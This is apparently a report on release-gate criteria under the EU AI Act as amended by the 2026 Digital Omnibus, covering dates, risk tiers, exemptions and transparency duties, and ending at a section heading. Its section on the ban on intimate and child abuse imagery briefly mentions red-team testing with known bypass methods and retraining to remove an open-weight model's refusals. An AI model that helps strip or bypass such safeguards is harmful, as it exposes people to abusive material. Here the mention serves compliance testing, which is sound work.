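# Deployment-gate criteria for AI systems by risk tier under the EU AI Act in 2026

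## What the AI Act requires before release, and from what date

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which starts on 2 August 2028. Its rules for AI systems depend on the risk that a system's use poses. The Act bans some uses, sets many requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires almost nothing for a spam filter. A separate chapter covers the large general-purpose models on which many systems run. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed most of the high-risk rules. A company that releases an AI system in December 2026 therefore needs to know which parts of the Act already apply to it, as well as what they require.

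A deployment gate is a point in a company's release process that an AI system may pass only when specified evidence exists and a named person has approved it. Each condition the approver checks is a gate criterion. A criterion is blocking if failing it stops the release, and conditional if the release may go ahead with limits and a deadline to fix the failure. The term comes from companies rather than the Act, but gates suit the Act because so many of its requirements are tied to the moment of release.

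The amended AI Act attaches duties to three events, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system on the EU market in the course of business, paid or free. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's own use. The third event is use. The Act mostly does not apply before these events, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that precede release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

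Turning a legal duty into a release criterion means deciding what evidence would show compliance, who signs off, and from what date failure blocks the release. For example, Article 47 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the criterion is that the declaration exists and identifies the system being released. Duties that continue after release are harder to turn into criteria, because a check before release can confirm that a monitoring plan exists but not that anyone will follow it.

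### Providers and deployers

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

A company that builds a tool only for its own staff is a provider, because the definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use". An insurer whose data team builds a claims-sorting tool and hands it to the claims department, for example, has put that tool into service. The insurer is also the deployer, so both sets of duties apply to it. Reading "under its own name" to exclude unbranded internal tools would leave the words "for own use" with almost nothing to cover. A company is still a provider if it hires a contractor to write the code, since the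 definition of provider includes anyone who has a system developed. A company that buys a finished product and uses it as sold is normally a deployer only.

The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that release a system in the EU, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2 excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

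### Levels of risk and the role of standards

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four risk levels. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in education. The high-risk level includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems are mainly chatbots and generators of synthetic content, whose providers and deployers must make certain disclosures to people. Everything else is minimal risk. The level depends on the use, so the same language model can be part of a minimal-risk writing aid and a high-risk recruitment tool. Some systems in a high-risk area are exempt from the high-risk rules because their provider has assessed them as posing no significant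 risk, but they have their own paperwork requirements. The disclosure duties apply in addition to the high-risk rules, so a chatbot that screens job applicants has to satisfy both.

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on technical standards to make them concrete. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity does not extend to other requirements, so conforming to a quality management standard does not show that a system is accurate. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must show that it is adequate without the benefit of the presumption.

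If standards do not arrive, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Voluntary codes of practice lack that effect. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) makes this point about the code for general-purpose models.

### The timetable

The dates below come from Articles 111 and 113 of the Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

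| Date | What starts to apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices; definitions; the duty to support staff's AI literacy | Binding now |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies; most rules on penalties | Binding now |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, including the transparency duties of Article 50 | Binding now |
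| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; the end of the grace period for marking synthetic content | Binding now |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | Not yet binding |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | Not yet binding |

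The grace period covered only the machine-readable marking of synthetic content under Article 50(2), and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. A generator released on or after that date had to mark its output from the start. Separate concessions cover high-risk systems released before their own deadlines, as long as their design does not change significantly.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have started to apply. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Journal on 24 July. Summaries differ on when it became law, and the European Parliament's research note gives 29 May as the adoption date.

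### The debate over the delay

The Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The official reason for the change is that the standards, guidance, national authorities and assessment arrangements needed to support the law were late. In recitals 2 and 40 of the amending law, the European Union says these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had reported the same problems from its consultations when it proposed the change. It had asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to an earlier edition of the European Parliament's research note (European Parliament, 2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre had called it crucial that the standards come out before the high-risk duties began.

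Article 43 normally lets the provider of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Where no such standards exist, and no common specifications replace them, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an authority has designated to assess such systems. Without the delay, a provider could have had no lawful way to release a sound product, because there were no standards and too few designated bodies. Most other Annex III systems would not have faced this problem, because their providers assess themselves in any case, but they would have had no agreed standards to assess against. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, whose credit-scoring tools fall under Annex III, welcomed the extra time.

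Raposo (2026), who had already objected that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, criticises the Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for changing too little, and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". On this view, they only delay the problem. One could also make the opposite complaint on behalf of the people these systems judge, because an applicant whom a CV filter rejects in early 2027 will have none of the protections that the high-risk rules were meant to provide by then. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, places the changes in a wider political argument over innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

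Raposo's charge that the Omnibus made only cosmetic changes largely holds for the high-risk requirements. The Omnibus did not change the articles on risk management, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness, and it made small changes to those on data and technical documentation. Its changes elsewhere were larger. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery largely out of the Act and into sectoral law, and reduced the paperwork for smaller companies. It also made a substantive change by adding the new ban on intimate and child abuse material.

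The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so the usefulness of the delay depends on what is published before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring systems after release. If it publishes on that date, Annex III providers will have three months to use the guidance. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. A company that waits for the full set before it writes its high-risk criteria may have very little time left to meet them. It is safer to adopt those criteria now as company policy, each with the date on which it becomes law.

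### Conformity assessment and registration before December 2027

The postponement raises a question about when those criteria apply. Chapter III of the Act, on high-risk systems, has five sections. Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, Section 2 sets the requirements for them, Section 3 sets the duties of providers and deployers, and Section 4 covers notified bodies. Section 5, Articles 40 to 49, covers standards, conformity assessment (the procedure that shows before release that a system meets the requirements), the declaration of conformity, the CE marking and registration in an EU database.

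Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the provision on dates, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and lists exceptions. Section 4 of Chapter III has applied since August 2025, while Sections 1, 2 and 3 do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Section 5 (Articles 40 to 49) is not among the exceptions, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider could conclude that its CV-screening tool already needs a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database.

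The release duties in Section 5 almost certainly do not apply yet. They concern "high-risk AI systems", and a system becomes high-risk only under Article 6, which belongs to Section 1 and does not yet apply. The Act also defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a system fulfils the requirements of Section 2. Until those requirements bind, a provider has no compliance to demonstrate in the assessment or to state in the declaration of conformity. Article 111 supports this reading, since its concession for older systems runs to "the date of application of Chapter III", which suggests that only the chapter's deferred dates count.

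Article 49(2) is harder to date because it requires providers to register systems that they have concluded are *not* high-risk, so the argument from the term "high-risk" does not cover it. But providers must reach that conclusion under Article 6(3), which is also deferred, so the better reading is that this registration duty also starts on 2 December 2027. This is an inference from the text, because recital 40 gives reasons for deferring Sections 1 to 3 but does not explain why Section 5 was left out. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this reading. It lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as those that authorities have enforced since August 2026, and does not mention registration.

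The August 2026 date still has some effect, because Articles 40 and 41 also allow standards and common specifications for general-purpose models, whose providers already have duties to meet. For high-risk systems, criteria drawn from Articles 43, 47, 48 and 49 should carry the same dates as the requirements they serve, which are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

### Enforcement and fines

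Market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, enforce most of the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it also has exclusive charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. Its exclusive charge extends to AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

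The AI Office therefore supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a software firm builds on another company's model. Exceptions to the AI Office's supervision include systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure systems, and some systems of banks, police and border authorities. National authorities also supervise businesses that only use either kind of system, unless the business belongs to the provider's corporate group.

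For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect and seal premises, order access to a system and accept binding commitments from a company. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. If one of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body.

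Article 99 sets the maximum fines at three levels. Prohibited practices can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, as Holistic AI notes in a guide to the deadlines. Breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Except for prohibited practices, the Omnibus extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. Article 101 sets a separate maximum of €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models, which has applied only since August 2026.

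Enforcement of the duties already in force formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and there appears to have been no public fine or formal decision under the Act as of early December. The European AI Board, where member states coordinate their approach, met on 17 September with enforcement priorities, recent incidents and cooperation between authorities on its agenda. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, wrote in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that this looked like the plan of a regulator that already had cases. The agenda is weak evidence for that, because authorities still deciding where to begin could discuss the same items.

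## Sorting a system into a risk tier

A company can sort any system by answering six questions in order. Is it an AI system? Does Article 5 prohibit what it does? Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I? Does Annex III list its use? If so, does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply? Do the transparency duties also apply? The order matters mainly because a prohibition overrides everything after it, so testing and paperwork cannot make a banned recruitment tool lawful. Only the rules on prohibitions and transparency are already binding, so a company that applies the others today does so voluntarily.

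A system's risk tier is not always clear. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, sorted 106 systems used in companies under a draft of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The study came before the final text of Article 6(3), so the unclear share may be different now.

The main guidance for doubtful cases is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they were expected on 2 February. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended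 its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not appear to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so it advises companies that depart from them to put their reasons in writing. This is sensible even while the guidelines are a draft, since no other official reading is as detailed.

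### The system and its intended purpose

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release but does not have to. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as a payroll calculator that applies fixed tax bands.

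Software that doesn't use machine learning may still be AI. The Omnibus added a list of AI types for use in designating notified bodies, and it includes expert systems, knowledge-based systems, and systems based on search and optimisation. At this first question, the company records how the software gets from input to output. If it concludes that the software is not AI, it also records which part of the definition the software does not meet.

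It must then decide which components belong to the system. Suppose one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with a job description and a third drafts a shortlist. The European Commission would treat the three as one system, because their joint output influences a decision about a person. The Commission says this approach is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

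A system's risk tier depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the sales examples show the assistant ranking job applicants.

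This reading is open to objection because the Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and only the intended purpose decides the tier. A provider that never mentioned recruitment has arguably not specified it as an intended purpose. But this argument contradicts the regulator's published view, so relying on it is risky. A company that does not want recruiters as customers can instead name the excluded uses in every document and have someone check the sales material before release, which takes little effort. The record should state the intended purpose in a sentence or two and include copies of the materials that support it.

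### Prohibited practices

Since the Omnibus, Article 5(1) has ten entries. The Commission's general guide to the Act counts nine practices, apparently because it treats the two newest as one. In short form, the Act prohibits:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
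- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions
- generating non-consensual intimate material
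- generating child sexual abuse material.

Consumer products are most likely to come near the ban on manipulation. It applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The provider need not have intended the distortion, since the ban covers techniques that have it as their objective or their effect. A sales chatbot that recommends the more expensive of two phones therefore falls outside the ban, but one that invents a medical danger to sell someone an unaffordable loan may not. The company should record what the system optimises for, such as sales or time spent, and how testers looked for deceptive tactics.

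Employers are more likely to break the ban on emotion recognition by accident, because the function can come as one feature of call-centre or video-interview software. Article 5 bans it in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is lawful but high-risk under Annex III. So a tool that infers callers' anger from their voices is high-risk, but an employer is banned from using it on its own call handlers. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include virtual spaces and to cover self-employed people.

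The draft guidelines also limit emotion recognition to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm. Inferring emotion from the words someone typed does not count. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the Commission applies the same limit in its separate guidelines on prohibited practices. A company that analyses the mood of staff messages should record that its tool uses text alone and check whether the tool monitors workers, since that could make it high-risk anyway.

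### The ban on intimate and child abuse material

The two newest prohibitions, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1), are unusual because whether they apply to a system can depend on how good its safeguards are. Any company that releases a system that can generate or edit images, video or audio therefore needs a test before release. The Omnibus text that the EU adopted leads to four steps for this test.

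1. Decide whether the system could produce the material at all. Point (ba) covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Cartoons fall outside it, and so do edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual content. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it.
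2. Ask whether producing this material is the system's intended purpose. If it is, the release stops. A tool meant for explicit images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.
3. If the purpose is different, ask whether the output is still "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification. Relevant factors include the system's design, training, capabilities and user-facing functions.
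4. If it is, check for reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, taking account of foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once someone observes or reports it. Without them, the release stops.

Recital 12 of the Omnibus gives examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on notices from the public. A company does not need all of them. But because the test covers correction as well as prevention, by the day of release it needs a working channel for reports and someone responsible for acting on them.

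"Adequate" is hard to apply because neither Article 5(1a) nor the recital sets a failure rate. The article requires safeguards that reliably prevent the output, while under the recital it is enough for safeguards to match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Each company therefore has to choose and defend its own rate. It could require, for example, that testers using known methods of bypassing safeguards get no prohibited output in 1,000 attempts. But if the attempts are independent, that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts. A service with many users needs more attempts in testing, and monitoring afterwards.

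Testing whether a system will generate child abuse material is legally risky, because the tester may create illegal material. The ban makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law, and recital 13 of the Omnibus mentions red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Because the defence depends on national law, a company should get legal clearance in the country where the testing takes place. It can also test only whether the system refuses before generating anything.

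Providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot filter outputs or block users as they could on a service they run themselves. Under the recital, corrective measures are judged in light of how the provider distributes the system. It is unclear whether a few hours of retraining to remove a model's refusals would count as "significant technical modification". A cautious provider would remove the relevant training data rather than rely on refusals alone.

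The rule for deployers is narrower and covers only using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for ordinary adverts is not in breach, even if the generator accidentally produces such material.

### Safety components and regulated products

Article 6(1) makes a system high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Products covered by these laws include toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment, vehicles and aircraft. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

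A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that a component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and the like. However, Article 6(1b) still covers any such system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider describes it as a convenience.

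The European Commission wrote its draft before the new wording became law, but its examples use the same two tests. A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell has a safety function. Software that times the closing of lift doors may exist only for efficiency, but it could injure someone if it fails. Software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a large bill.

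The draft's test is whether failure "could" endanger someone, while Article 6(1b) uses "would". The Commission narrows this difference by adding that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. To answer this question, the company should list how the system can fail, what the product would then do, and whether anything else in the design prevents harm. The instructions and marketing are enough to show whether a safety function was intended, but not to rule out danger from failure.

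Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. According to the European Commission, a system stays in the high-risk tier even if the manufacturer uses this option. The manufacturer can still use the option for a high-risk system, but must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference no longer meets the third-party assessment condition, provided those risks do not affect health and safety.

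For machinery, the record should name the product law and its section of Annex I, because the section determines where the requirements come from. Products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, must meet the AI Act's own high-risk requirements. Products in Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, must meet requirements set by their sector's own law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The robot-cell camera is still classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's articles on data, testing and oversight no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

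### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III lists uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, and a system is covered only if its intended purpose matches a listed use, even if it falls within one of the areas. The table shortens the uses and follows the order of the annex.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; categorisation by sensitive traits; emotion recognition |
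| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Admission; evaluating learning; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; decisions on terms, promotion or termination; allocating tasks by behaviour or traits; monitoring and evaluating workers |
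| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing and risk in life and health insurance; emergency calls and triage |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment; examining applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts and alternative dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

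At this stage, the European Commission rejects the common argument that a system belongs in a lower tier because a person makes the final decision. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The person's role can matter later, when the company considers the exemptions.

Small differences in purpose can change a product's risk tier. A gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, so it falls outside the biometric uses. If the gate also checks the face against a police database, it performs remote identification, which is one of those uses. The employment uses include a tool that searches professional networking sites and gives a recruiter a shortlist, but not one that helps applicants improve their own CVs, because the employer has no control over that tool and it plays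 no part in selection.

Several high-risk uses cover only natural persons, meaning people rather than legal entities. Software that scores a company's creditworthiness from its accounts is therefore not high-risk. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It says they are natural persons, but also that scoring the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the rule if the system uses only business data. In a one-person business, business and personal data can be hard to separate. A lender that relies on this example should record every data field and explain why none describes the owner's personal finances.

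The draft's reading of worker monitoring is also contestable. Annex III refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" performance and behaviour. The European Commission reads this as monitor *or* evaluate, so it includes tools that systematically track workers without evaluating them. An employer could object that the legislators wrote "and". The draft excludes tools that alert only the worker, such as a warning that an email is about to go to the wrong person, and tools used purely for safety or to protect property. The tier can therefore depend on who sees the output, so the record should list everyone who receives it.

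### The four exemptions

A system with a use listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex I.

A narrow procedural task changes the form or place of information without any assessment of its content. Sorting university applications by course qualifies, but labelling documents as more or less useful does not, because the label affects what the reader looks at.

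A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity. For example, a writing assistant can tidy a manager's finished promotion report, as long as the rating and recommendation stay the same. If it proposes a substantially different result, it is doing more than improving the report.

The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns. A university could use one to find a lecturer whose marking has become harsher. The human assessment must already be complete, and the system must not replace or influence it without proper human review. According to the Commission, a proper review examines both the system's alert and the material behind the original decision.

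Preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching, come before an assessment. For example, a system performs a preparatory task when it gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without recommending how to decide the case.

The draft is not entirely clear about how much a provider has to prove. It says that meeting one condition is enough, with no separate assessment of risk, but also that the conditions must be read in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), under which the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In practice this works like a second test, so the provider should record which condition applies and why the output does not affect the substance of the decision.

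A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability, health or likely behaviour. The exemptions are for systems that do not shape a judgement about a person, but a system that profiles people makes such a judgement itself, even if it plays only a small part in the process.

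Profiling counts even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from past hiring patterns, which could fit the third condition. It stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An audit of past hiring that uses anonymised data and evaluates no individual can be exempt. Recording someone's age or height is not necessarily profiling, and neither is assessing the customs risk of a shipment from its route and contents. Checking for profiling first saves time, because the four conditions are irrelevant if the system profiles people.

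The draft is inconsistent about AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little supervision. One paragraph treats linked components as high-risk if they serve a high-risk purpose together, but another could mean that no component of an agentic system can be exempt. The narrower reading is more convincing, because under the broader one an interview scheduler would lose its exemption as soon as an agent could call it. But if the agent also ranks the candidates, the company should classify the whole arrangement as high-risk.

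The draft's employment examples show how the listed uses and the exemptions work together.

| Function | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job descriptions | The system decides what skills the job needs | A recruiter supplies the tasks and skills, and the system only writes the text (exempted) |
| Job adverts | The system targets people by browsing habits or background | The system chooses websites by their content (outside Annex III) |
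| Applications | The system scores answers or shortlists candidates | The system copies facts from CVs into a searchable database (exempted) |
| Shifts and tasks | The system allocates work by punctuality, acceptance rates or ratings | The system allocates work by availability, location or a required licence (outside Annex III) |
| Training | Results affect appraisal, pay or promotion | Results of voluntary training go only to the employee (outside Annex III) |
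| Attendance | The system scores or flags employees | The system compiles times that staff entered themselves (exempted) |

Before release, the provider of an exempted system must still document its assessment and register the system in the EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain which part of Annex III the system falls under, identify the exemption and the reasons for it, and explain why the system does not profile people. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can fine the provider and order it to comply.

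The Omnibus deleted two items from the database entry required by Annex VIII: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry will still name the exemption claimed, but a customer that wants the reasons will have to ask the provider, and can make the answer a condition of purchase.

### Transparency duties

The last question is whether the system has transparency duties under Article 50. It applies to every system that Article 5 doesn't prohibit, whatever the earlier answers were. Article 50 covers systems that talk to people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data. A system exempted under Article 6(3) can still have these duties, because the exemption removes only the high-risk classification. The company records each function that triggers a duty, and whether the duty falls on it as provider,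 deployer or both. If the answer to every question is no, the system is minimal-risk.

### The classification record

The classification record brings these answers together for whoever approves the release. The law specifically requires only the assessment of an exempted system, starting in December 2027. The rest is company policy, but without it a company would struggle to explain later why it released a recruitment tool without high-risk checks.

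| Entry | Contents | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, components and models; actions that any agent can trigger; why it is or is not AI | A new component, model or connection to another system |
| Intended purpose | Purpose and excluded uses, with copies of instructions and sales materials | A new group of customers, use or marketing claim |
| Prohibited practices | An answer for each practice; for content generators, test results and safeguards | A report of misuse, a new way around the safeguards, or a model update |
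| Annex I | Product law and section; safety function; failure analysis; type of assessment required | A change in product design, or an incident that reveals a new type of failure |
| Annex III | The uses considered; data fields; who receives the output | A new data source or recipient, or an amendment to the annex |
| Exemption | The condition relied on; effect on decisions; absence of profiling; registration | A new score or ranking, or evidence that staff follow the output without question |
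| Transparency | Each function that triggers a duty | A new chat, content-generation or biometric function |
| Result | Tier or tiers, doubts, departures from official guidance, date and approver | New guidelines, a court ruling or the next scheduled review |

The company should also record any doubt about the system's tier. If two readings of the law are plausible, it should write down both and what each would require. It can then choose the high-risk reading when the system affects someone's job, income or safety, despite the extra work. For a tool with little effect on anyone, the lower tier may be reasonable if the company gives specific reasons. The approver should be able to see that the choice was deliberate.

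Evidence from use can show that a system is misclassified even when its documentation supports the classification. For example, a provider might exempt a benefits tool because it only retrieves legal provisions, then release an update that adds a suggested outcome. If officers accept the suggestion in 98 of 100 cases, the tool probably influences decisions, regardless of its instructions. A company can ask its customers for these figures, or collect them itself if it is the deployer.

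Companies may need to revisit a system's classification record when the law changes, even if the system stays the same. The European Commission must review the Annex III list every year, and can amend both the list and the exemption conditions without a new act of Parliament and Council. The final guidelines are likely to come before any such amendment. Companies that relied on the draft guidelines should note which examples they used, so that they can quickly find the affected systems if the Commission changes those examples.

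## Lower-risk systems: minimal-risk tools, chatbots and generated content

Most AI software an ordinary company runs, such as spam filters, stock forecasts and transcription tools, is minimal-risk. Once the company has ruled out the prohibited practices, its only remaining duty under the AI Act concerns its own staff. Chatbots and content generators must also meet the transparency duties of Article 50.

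### Minimal-risk tools and AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the tier of their systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the article but kept a duty on companies. Under the first paragraph of the new version, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on their behalf. The original article required measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, while the amended one adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The other two paragraphs require the Commission and the member states to help companies, and the European AI Board to adopt recommendations.

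So a company must take some measures and should be able to show what they were, but employees don't have to pass an exam. The measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. For a spam filter, a page of notes for the IT team is probably enough. Buyers who rely on a stock forecast need to know when it tends to be wrong, for instance after a price change. A dated copy of the material and a list of who received it are enough evidence for a deployment gate.

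The remaining criteria for a minimal-risk gate come from other laws or the company's own judgement. The gate below fits on one page.

| Item | What the approver checks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Name, version, supplier, users and connected systems | Company's choice |
| Classification record | Why no higher tier applies, and that no function triggers Article 50 | Company's choice |
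| Owner | A named person who receives fault reports and can switch the system off | Company's choice |
| AI literacy | Guidance suited to the people who will run and use the system | AI Act, Article 4; binding now |
| Quality test | Results on a sample of real tasks, compared with the current method | Company's choice, unless a contract or product law sets a standard |
| Security test | Access rights, known vulnerabilities, and what the system can reach if someone manipulates it | Data protection law where it handles personal data; the Cyber Resilience Act for many digital products, mostly from December 2027; otherwise company's choice |
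| Data protection check | Purpose, legal basis, retention, supplier's terms, and whether the law requires an impact assessment | General Data Protection Regulation; binding now where it handles personal data |

A missing classification record or an unresolved data protection problem should block the release. If a quality result is weak, the release can be conditional. For example, a forecasting tool that does badly on new products could go live for established products, with a month to fix the new-product forecasts.

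The classification record matters most because small features can move a tool out of this tier. A tool that transcribes meetings has no transparency duties. If its developer adds a summary button, the developer may have to mark the summaries because they are generated text.

### Article 50 and its official guidelines

Article 50 contains four duties. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Deployers must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes and certain published texts. A single product can trigger several of these duties.

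The most detailed interpretation of all four is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. Like the draft on high-risk classification, the guidelines are not binding. Their cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed their application until they were formally adopted in all languages. The Commission's website now describes them as adopted, and by early November it offered them in every official language except Romanian.

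### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

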